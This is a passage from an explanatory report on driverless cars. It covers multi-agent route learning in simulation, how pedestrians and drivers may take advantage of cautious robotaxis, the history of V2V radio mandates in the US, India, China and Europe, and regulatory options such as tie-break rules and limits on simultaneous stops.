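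When only one car was learning, every algorithm tested quickly found the right route. With ten cars learning, five of the seven algorithms still hadn't settled after about 8,000 days, or almost 22 years of daily trips. IPPO and MAPPO, variants of the PPO method mentioned in the previous section, did settle, but they took thousands of days when everyone had started on Route 0. The table shows how much time each human driver lost in total over that period (a minus sign means time saved).

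| Algorithm | Settled on the right route? | Starting on Route 0 | Starting on Route 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IPPO | Yes | 12.9 hours | −0.2 hours |
| MAPPO | Yes | 11.8 hours | −0.2 hours |
| ISAC | No | 33.3 hours | −4.8 hours |
| MASAC | No | 33.3 hours | −4.8 hours |
| QMIX | No | 36.2 hours | −4.0 hours |
| VDN | No | 32.9 hours | −4.7 hours |
| IQL | No | 33.7 hours | −3.9 hours |

Losing 33 hours over about 8,100 days is 15 seconds a day, which is a lot on a trip of under a minute. Drivers who started on Route 1 saved a little time because they had priority over any driverless car that tried Route 0. The driverless cars did worse in that case, averaging 78 to 84 seconds a trip under the five algorithms that never settled.

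The learning fails because the traffic each car learns from changes as the other cars learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Route 0 takes 50 seconds plus 5 for every car on Route 1, while Route 1 always takes 65. A car that learns alone finds that Route 0 takes 50 seconds, so it stays there. But if nine other cars are also learning and each tries both routes equally often, four or five of them are on Route 1 on a typical day. Route 0 then takes about 72 seconds, so the car learns to avoid it. If the others later go back to Route 0, that lesson becomes wrong even though the road hasn't changed. Two companies that keep retraining their cars in response to each other have the same problem.

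In some runs, problems began with only three to five learning cars, or about 14% to 23% of the traffic. These figures don't estimate when a real city would have problems, because Psarou and colleagues chose a network with two stable patterns, one better than the other, and each car was a large part of the traffic. Real networks have many more routes, and a single car's choice rarely affects anyone much.

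A company could also train its cars in simulation and put them on the road only once their route choices had settled. Psarou and colleagues argue that some of the learning would still have to happen in real traffic, because nobody has an accurate enough model of how people choose routes. That may be too pessimistic, since an operator could limit how many cars try new routes on any day. No big operator appears to have said whether its cars learn routes this way.

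Training the cars centrally might help, but the study's results on this are hard to interpret. In one case, central training produced an average trip of 39.5 seconds, well below the 53 seconds that the paper treats as the best possible. In another, it left human drivers with trips of 84 seconds.

### When people change their behavior

In the simulations described so far, the human drivers never changed their habits. When Psarou and colleagues gave them a 10% chance of switching routes, even the two successful algorithms moved traffic from the better pattern to the worse one. The human drivers' trips then averaged 74 seconds with IPPO and 78 with MAPPO, compared with 56 and 51 when they didn't adapt. But the 10% is an assumption rather than a measurement of how people respond to driverless cars.

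In one of the small experiments mentioned earlier, people left shorter gaps behind an automated car, which could recover some of the capacity lost to cautious cars. In the earlier example with 25% cautious cars, the lane carried 1,920 vehicles an hour. It would carry about 1,960 if people followed the cautious cars at 1.3 seconds instead of 1.5. But drivers who follow more closely have less time to react when the car ahead stops, and most of the serious Waymo crashes reviewed earlier were rear-end collisions.

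Drivers can also take advantage of a cautious car by moving into the gap in front of it. The car then has to drop back to restore its gap, which may let someone else in. Stern and colleagues limited how large a gap their software would leave partly for this reason, although nobody could change lanes on their track. The Interstate 24 team programmed the car to brake more gently when another vehicle cut in at a safe distance. These precautions show that engineers expect the problem, but they don't show how often drivers deliberately choose cautious cars to cut in front of.

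*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Adam Millard-Ball, 2018) models crossing the street as a game of chicken, like the merge in the first section. Pedestrians usually wait because the driver might be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. If driverless cars reliably stop, pedestrians no longer have that reason to wait.

Suppose a pedestrian considers being hit 10,000 times as bad as having to wait. She should cross only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in 10,000. If human drivers fail to stop once in 1,000 times and driverless cars once in 100,000, she waits for human drivers but crosses in front of driverless cars. Pedestrians therefore interrupt the safer car more often. If it normally drives at 30 km/h and loses eight seconds to a pedestrian every 200 metres, its average speed falls to 22.5 km/h.

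Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians could cross in front of driverless cars with impunity, which might make cities more pleasant to walk in but the cars slower and less attractive to use. The argument is sound if people trust the cars to stop, can tell which ones are driverless and care mainly about their own time. Politeness or worry about software errors could make them hold back. Stepping into the road also remains dangerous while most cars have human drivers, so this behavior might increase sharply only once driverless cars are common.

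Cyclists face a similar choice when they decide whether to pull out in front of a car. Arguments that cyclists and pedestrians will take advantage of robotaxis are easier to find than measurements of whether they already do. A useful study would follow the same streets for several years, because people need time to learn how the cars will respond. The April 2026 survey of traffic simulation found no large-scale data of this kind.

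### Which shares are real?

Most of the evidence about high driverless shares comes from simulation, and the two main physical experiments used cars with people at the wheel.

| Setting | Share of controlled or driverless cars | Driverless? | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring road | About 5% | No | Closed track |
| Interstate 24 | 1–3% expected | No | Public motorway |
| Today's robotaxi cities | Low on average, high near depots | Yes | Public streets, mostly incident reports |
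| Two-route network | 5–45% | Yes | Simulation |
| Junctions with reservations | Up to 100% | Yes | Simulation |

No city appears to have published measurements of ordinary traffic with a known driverless share of 10% or more. Driverless cars have briefly made up a very high share of the traffic on small stretches of public street. After the July 4 fireworks, for example, a passenger saw a row of Waymos with no ordinary car among them. But that was in gridlock that had several other causes, so we can infer little from it about how such traffic would normally flow.

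## Who decides whether cars must communicate, and how they are tested together?

Several of the remedies described so far work only if companies adopt the same ones. A car can negotiate a merge by radio only if the other car's radio is compatible, and a tie-breaking rule ends a standoff only if both cars follow it. Governments can require a common choice or leave companies to agree on one. The United States proposed requiring V2V radios in new cars but later dropped the plan, while India now proposes to require them.

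### Why few people want the first radio

Suppose a car radio costs *c* and would be worth *B* to its owner if every other car had one. If a share *e* of cars have compatible radios and cars mix at random, the radio is worth about *e* × *B*, so a buyer gains only if *e* is above *c*/*B*. With an invented cost of $200 and a full value of $1,000, the threshold is 20%. Below that, nobody has a reason to buy, although everyone would be $800 better off if all cars had radios. Like the merge, this is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, but here one outcome, in which all cars have radios, is better for everybody than the other, in which none do.

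Each buyer also makes the radios that other people already own more useful. When 15% of cars have radios, one more is worth $150 to its buyer and another $150 to the existing owners combined. The radio costs $200 and is worth $300 in total, but the buyer compares only their own $150 with the price. Economists call this a network externality. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017) used it to justify requiring radios in all new light vehicles. The agency expected that without a requirement, a critical mass of equipped cars would take many years to develop, if it developed at all.

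Even a mandate works slowly, because it usually covers only new cars. Suppose that owners replace one car in fifteen each year, starting with the oldest:

| Years after the mandate starts | Cars with radios | Encounters in which both cars have one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 11% |
| 10 | 67% | 44% |
| 15 | 100% | 100% |

A robotaxi operator is better placed than a private buyer because it can equip its whole fleet at once. At $300 a car, the top of the range estimated for the American proposal, radios for Waymo's 4,000 or so cars would cost about $1.2 million. Robotaxi equipment might well cost more, but price is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Waymo's cars can already exchange information through its servers, so much of the extra value of direct radios would come from communicating with other companies' cars, which is impossible until those companies fit compatible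 radios too.

At least one developer has shown interest in using C-V2X. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2023), which regulates commercial radio in the United States, listed a private automated vehicle company among those asking for early permission to use C-V2X.

### The case for relying on the car's own sensors

The main argument against a mandate is that cars can get much of the benefit without radios. In 2020, the FCC took away some of the spectrum set aside for cars, partly for this reason. Its *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) explains that the FCC found that other technology or frequencies already provided the planned safety features, or could provide them.

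NHTSA had heard a version of this argument before its 2017 proposal and rejected it. The agency argued that radios and sensors complement each other, because radio signals can reach a car around a corner or behind another vehicle. It also put V2V's range at 300 metres or more, nearly double that of some sensors then in use. The sensors on today's robotaxis probably have a longer range, but they still can't detect a car behind a building.

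The second objection is security. NHTSA received more than 350 comments on the proposal from individual citizens, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2023). Most commenters were worried about cybersecurity, privacy or the health effects of radio waves. NHTSA had proposed firewalls to help stop an attacker from using the radio to reach the rest of the car. That is sensible when the radio only warns a human driver, but a driverless car's software has to receive the messages to use them, so a firewall can filter them but can't block them all.

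Cost matters more to companies that sell cars to the public than to robotaxi operators. *Auto firms comfortable with V2V rollout after longer implementation window* (Patel, 2026) reports that Indian carmakers were less concerned about the technology than about having enough time to introduce it. The chips and other parts remain expensive and in short supply worldwide, and executives at these companies said a rushed schedule could have raised car prices.

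Finally, a driverless car must stay safe when no message arrives, so its developer has to make it safe without radios anyway. Robotaxi companies' own statements on this are hard to find, but VSI Labs judges that most driverless deployments rely exclusively on their own sensors, which suggests that many developers find this argument persuasive.

The argument is strong for avoiding collisions but weaker for coordination. Better sensors don't show Car M whether Car L will go first, and neither do the basic safety messages that the American mandate would have required. The public debate about V2V has mostly concerned warning human drivers of a crash. Whether or not a country requires V2V for that purpose, two driverless cars could still end up waiting for each other at a double-parked van.

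### How the American mandate failed

In 1999, the FCC reserved 75 MHz of spectrum, from 5.850 to 5.925 GHz, for transport communications. In 2014, the U.S. Department of Transportation estimated that two kinds of V2V warning could prevent up to 592,000 crashes and save 1,083 lives a year. One warns drivers about to turn left across oncoming traffic, and the other warns drivers when it isn't safe to enter a junction.

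NHTSA announced its proposal in December 2016 and published it the next month. It would have required every new light vehicle to send and receive basic safety messages over DSRC, the Wi-Fi-based radio, or over another radio that could communicate with DSRC. The Eno Center for Transportation (2016) summarized the agency's projections for the fully deployed system:

| Prevented each year | Projected range |
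| --- | --- |
| Crashes | 400,000–600,000 |
| Injuries | 190,000–270,000 |
| Deaths | 780–1,800 |

*DOT Releases Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Vehicle to Vehicle Communications*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, put the cost at roughly $135 to $300 per new vehicle, or up to $5 billion in total, which is about right for one year's new vehicles. Dividing $5 billion by 1,083 lives gives about $4.6 million per life saved, not counting injuries or damage prevented. That figure assumes every car has a radio. If benefits follow the share of encounters in which both cars have one, the figure after five years would be about $42 million. A mandate can therefore look like a bad investment in its early years even if it looks worthwhile later, which makes it easy for a government to lose patience.

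These estimates also depended on how drivers would respond, since most of the benefit came from warning people in time. They are projections that were never tested nationwide.

Most organizations that commented on the proposal broadly supported a mandate. But in November 2020, while the proposal was still pending, the FCC gave the lower 45 MHz of the band to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses. It kept 30 MHz for transport and decided that transport users would have to switch from DSRC to C-V2X. One reason was that the services planned for DSRC had not materialized in 20 years. Carmakers and state transport officials objected, and two transport associations sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022.

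NHTSA then withdrew the mandate in November 2023, citing the new radio technology and the FCC's changes to the band. The FCC had taken away spectrum partly because few cars were using it, though the mandate would have put radios in every new car. NHTSA still believed V2V had great promise, but said it would need significant further analysis before deciding whether a standard was appropriate.

The FCC set the final technical rules for C-V2X in November 2024. Since February 2025, new licences have covered only C-V2X, and DSRC, which is older and incompatible with it, must stop operating by December 14, 2026, according to FCC (2025). Owners of DSRC equipment have to replace it or go without. Utah's transport department told the FCC that it couldn't turn off the units in its vehicles remotely and planned to replace them at night to limit disruption.

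ITS America, one of the two associations that had sued over the loss of spectrum, welcomed the new rules in *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024) because they allow road agencies and companies to deploy C-V2X without temporary waivers. The rules also remove one source of incompatibility by requiring all American cars that use this band to use C-V2X. But no federal rule requires a car to have a radio, and it's unclear how many American cars now carry a compatible one.

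The smaller band could also limit what cars send each other. 200 cars sharing their planned paths once a second would use an estimated 16% of a 10 MHz channel (see the earlier section on radio), and three such channels remain. That leaves room for a basic negotiation service, but it would have to share the channels with safety messages, sensor data and roadside equipment.

### India's draft mandate

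India has set out the most ambitious plan. At the start of August 2026, its transport ministry published a draft rule covering two-wheelers, cars, buses and lorries. (Patel dates the draft to Tuesday, August 4, while Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Proposes Mandatory V2V Safety Tech for All New Vehicles* dates it to the day before.) The draft has two stages:

- From October 2027, any vehicle that has a V2V system must meet a technical standard called AIS-230.
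- From October 1, 2028, every newly manufactured vehicle in the covered categories must have such a system.

AIS-230 specifies C-V2X in the band from 5.875 to 5.925 GHz. The band is 50 MHz wide, compared with the 30 MHz left in the United States.

The first stage ensures that radios from different manufacturers can communicate, but it gives nobody a reason to buy one. NHTSA had asked for comments on a similar "if-equipped" rule as an alternative to its own mandate, according to Wiley's alert. India would use such a rule for a year and then also require radios to be fitted. If most owners keep their vehicles for many years, the share with radios would still be low in 2030. That share would rise faster in a growing market than the table above suggests, because new vehicles would make up more of the traffic.

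The plan has already slipped from the Indian transport minister's earlier target of completing the rollout by the end of 2026. Autocar India's *Gadkari proposes mandatory V2V communication by end of 2026* cites reports that the programme would cost about 50 billion rupees. The earlier plan also included retrofitting older vehicles in later phases, which would speed up coverage considerably.

The August draft opened a 30-day consultation, according to Business Today's *India's next road safety upgrade* (2026). In its response, 5GAA, an association of car and telecommunications companies that promotes C-V2X, supported keeping 2028 as the initial date and noted that AIS-230 still had to be finalized. It suggested phasing in the mandate, with separate dates for new models and newly built vehicles of existing models, and timelines that vary by vehicle type. The rules were not final when NDTV's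 *How New Vehicles Will Get Crash Warnings With V2V Technology From 2028* appeared, and it's unclear whether the ministry has adopted them since.

The draft is meant to warn drivers about hazards such as sudden braking, not to let driverless cars negotiate. It could still help driverless cars, because they would receive the position and speed of, for example, a motorcycle hidden behind a bus. Once a vehicle has a suitable radio, adding negotiation messages may need only new software, although manufacturers would still have to agree on the messages.

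### China and Europe

China chose C-V2X early and reserved spectrum for it in 2018. Europe has been more divided. In 2019, the European Commission proposed rules that would have favoured ITS-G5, the European version of the Wi-Fi-based radio, but the member states rejected them. Volkswagen began fitting ITS-G5 to its Golf anyway. It is unclear how far either market has moved towards a common requirement as of 2026.

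China's most relevant new rule covers what a car must do when communication fails. In June 2026, drafters finished the version for approval of a mandatory national standard on the safety of automated driving systems, iFeng reports. Under the standard, when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car's own system must carry out a reasonable control strategy and may not leave the problem to remote staff.

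This is close to the rule proposed earlier for cars that lose their radio messages, and it applies directly to the stoppage in Wuhan. But much depends on what counts as reasonable. If the unconfirmed account of that evening is right, a standard that accepted any local response would have permitted the same traffic jam. The official text would need to specify whether a car may stop in a live traffic lane when it could drive to a safer place, and it still needs to be checked for this.

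### What American regulators ask about driverless cars that meet

Federal regulators took several actions on driverless cars in the summer of 2026, but none of those described here sets a specific requirement for how the cars interact with each other.

On June 26, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, which the agency's abstract describes as a voluntary programme first proposed in January 2025. Companies that joined would have reported and disclosed more about their cars in return for possible exemptions from vehicle standards, according to an alert by the law firm Crowell on Mondaq (2026). Independent assessors were also an essential part of the plan. NHTSA concluded that few companies would join, and an association of carmakers warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit for most applicants. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, wanted participation to be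 mandatory.

The failure resembles the problem with radios, because a company that joins a voluntary programme bears the burden of disclosure itself, while much of the benefit goes to regulators, the public and its competitors. The National Safety Council's proposal would have dealt with that, but it involved more regulation than the industry wanted.

On July 8, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers about driverless cars that had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. The agency called these failures a "functional insufficiency" rather than rare cases, and asked developers to present their solutions at meetings that month. The law firm Holland & Knight points out in another alert on Mondaq (2026) that the letter isn't a binding rule and sets no performance standard. The letter covers coordination between driverless cars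 only by implication. For example, a queue of Waymos all waiting for the first to move can block a fire engine, and a developer could prevent this either by improving how each car responds to sirens or by stopping the queue from forming.

The planned performance standards are the best opportunity for something more specific. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces $5 million over three years for a group called A2SCEND, which will gather data to help create the first performance standards for automated vehicles. The package also includes plans to update the agency's guidance on emergency responders, safety management, remote assistance and what a car does after a crash. It doesn't list encounters between driverless cars. But the standards don't exist yet, and the law firm Hunton (2026) describes the group as the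 industry's chance to define them instead of waiting for NHTSA.

NHTSA says the standards will have to meet American law's strict requirement of objectivity. That is difficult when two driverless cars are tested together, because each car's result depends on the other. A Waymo might pass with one version of Zoox's software and fail with the next, even though the Waymo hadn't changed. The regulator could publish a few fixed reference drivers for every car to be tested with, including a bold one and a very cautious one, much as every car in a crash test hits the same kind of barrier. But developers could tune their cars to those drivers, so the test should also pair each car with a copy of itself, as EVITA's developers did.

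NHTSA could act sooner through exemptions. In July, it allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, even though they don't meet some vehicle standards. NHTSA can adapt the exemption's oversight conditions as Zoox's technology develops, so it may be able to ask for records of encounters with other companies' cars, though it mentioned no such condition in its announcement.

States also have some authority over driverless cars. Hunton notes that Zoox still needs state authorizations and that California requires several permits. The federal government wants a single national standard, which would make it easier to apply a rule on encounters between driverless cars everywhere but could prevent a state from introducing one first.

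The European Union and the United Nations have their own approval rules for automated vehicles. It is unclear whether these require any test in which two driverless cars meet, so the gap in the American rules doesn't mean there is one elsewhere.

### Four practical options

Regulators and companies could make progress without requiring radios. The table compares four possible measures.

| Measure | Main cost | Support so far |
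| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify driverless pairs in crash reports | A few minutes per report | Indirect: the US transport secretary has called for national data-sharing |
| Test different developers' cars together | Connecting each company's software; the risk of revealing weaknesses | No clear sponsor; A2SCEND could be a host |
| Adopt a common tie-break | Reaching an agreement; occasional extra waiting | ETSI has tie-breaks for cars with radios |
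| Limit simultaneous stops | More staff, fewer cars or better backup driving | Partial: China's draft standard and a bill in Congress |

Requiring crash reports to state whether an automated system was driving the other vehicle, as suggested earlier, would add little work. At five minutes per crash, it would have taken Waymo about 117 hours for the 1,400 or so crashes it had reported by November 2025. Robotaxis are easy to recognize, so most answers would be reliable. Politics may be a bigger obstacle than the extra work, because NHTSA has recently been streamlining its crash reporting to remove duplicated requirements, although this question would not duplicate any other on the form.

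To cover standoffs too, operators could report each month how often their cars met other driverless cars and how many of those meetings left both cars stopped for more than, say, 30 seconds. This would cost slightly more, and operators would need to agree on what counts as a meeting. Otherwise a company that counted every driverless car within 100 metres would appear to have a much lower failure rate than one that counted only cars on conflicting paths.

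Each round of testing different companies' driving software together would take about 5,000 hours of computing, as estimated in the section on training. At an assumed $5 an hour, that would cost only $25,000. Most of the expense would be engineers' time spent connecting each company's software to a common simulator. A neutral organization could give each company its own detailed results and publish only the pairs of systems that fail some minimum standard. Companies would then find it less embarrassing to take part, but the public would learn less.

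Two driverless cars without radios need a shared tie-break rule based on something both can observe. If they meet head-on at a double-parked van, the rule could be that the car heading more nearly north goes first, or the one heading east if the street runs exactly east to west. Each car can work out both headings, and the rule never picks both cars. It should apply only when the law gives neither car priority and both have already waited a few seconds. Each car must also recognize the other as driverless, so human drivers wouldn't need to know the rule.

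The rule is arbitrary, but so is driving on the right. Its main weakness is that one car may misjudge the situation, for example by failing to recognize the other as driverless. That car would then keep waiting, which is no worse than having no rule, as long as the car that goes first still checks that its path is clear. Companies could adopt such a rule through a standards body like SAE without waiting for legislation. With six cars around the van, the rule would have to be more elaborate, such as letting the whole northbound queue through first.

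**Limits on simultaneous stops.** A regulator could require each operator to show that it can clear the road within a fixed time after any single failure. If the limit is 30 minutes and 20 staff each need five minutes to free a car, they can free 120 cars in time. An operator with 1,200 cars in a city would then meet the requirement only if no single failure could stop more than a tenth of them. It could hire more staff, put fewer cars on the road, or make the cars less likely to stop for the same reason. Releasing new software to a tenth of the fleet first would limit how many cars a faulty update could stop, but it wouldn't help with power cuts.

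A bill by Congressman Kevin Mullin of California would address the problems these stops cause for emergency services. According to Holland & Knight's alert, operators would need a hotline that answers within 30 seconds, which would rule out waits like the 53-minute wait in San Francisco. Officials could also order driverless cars to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and the cars would have to comply within two minutes. San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief support the bill.

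An order to avoid an area can keep more cars from joining a traffic jam, but it can't move those already stuck or reach a car that has lost its connection. A disconnected car must be able to get out of the traffic lane on its own. If dozens of others on the street are doing the same, they also need a way to decide which goes first.
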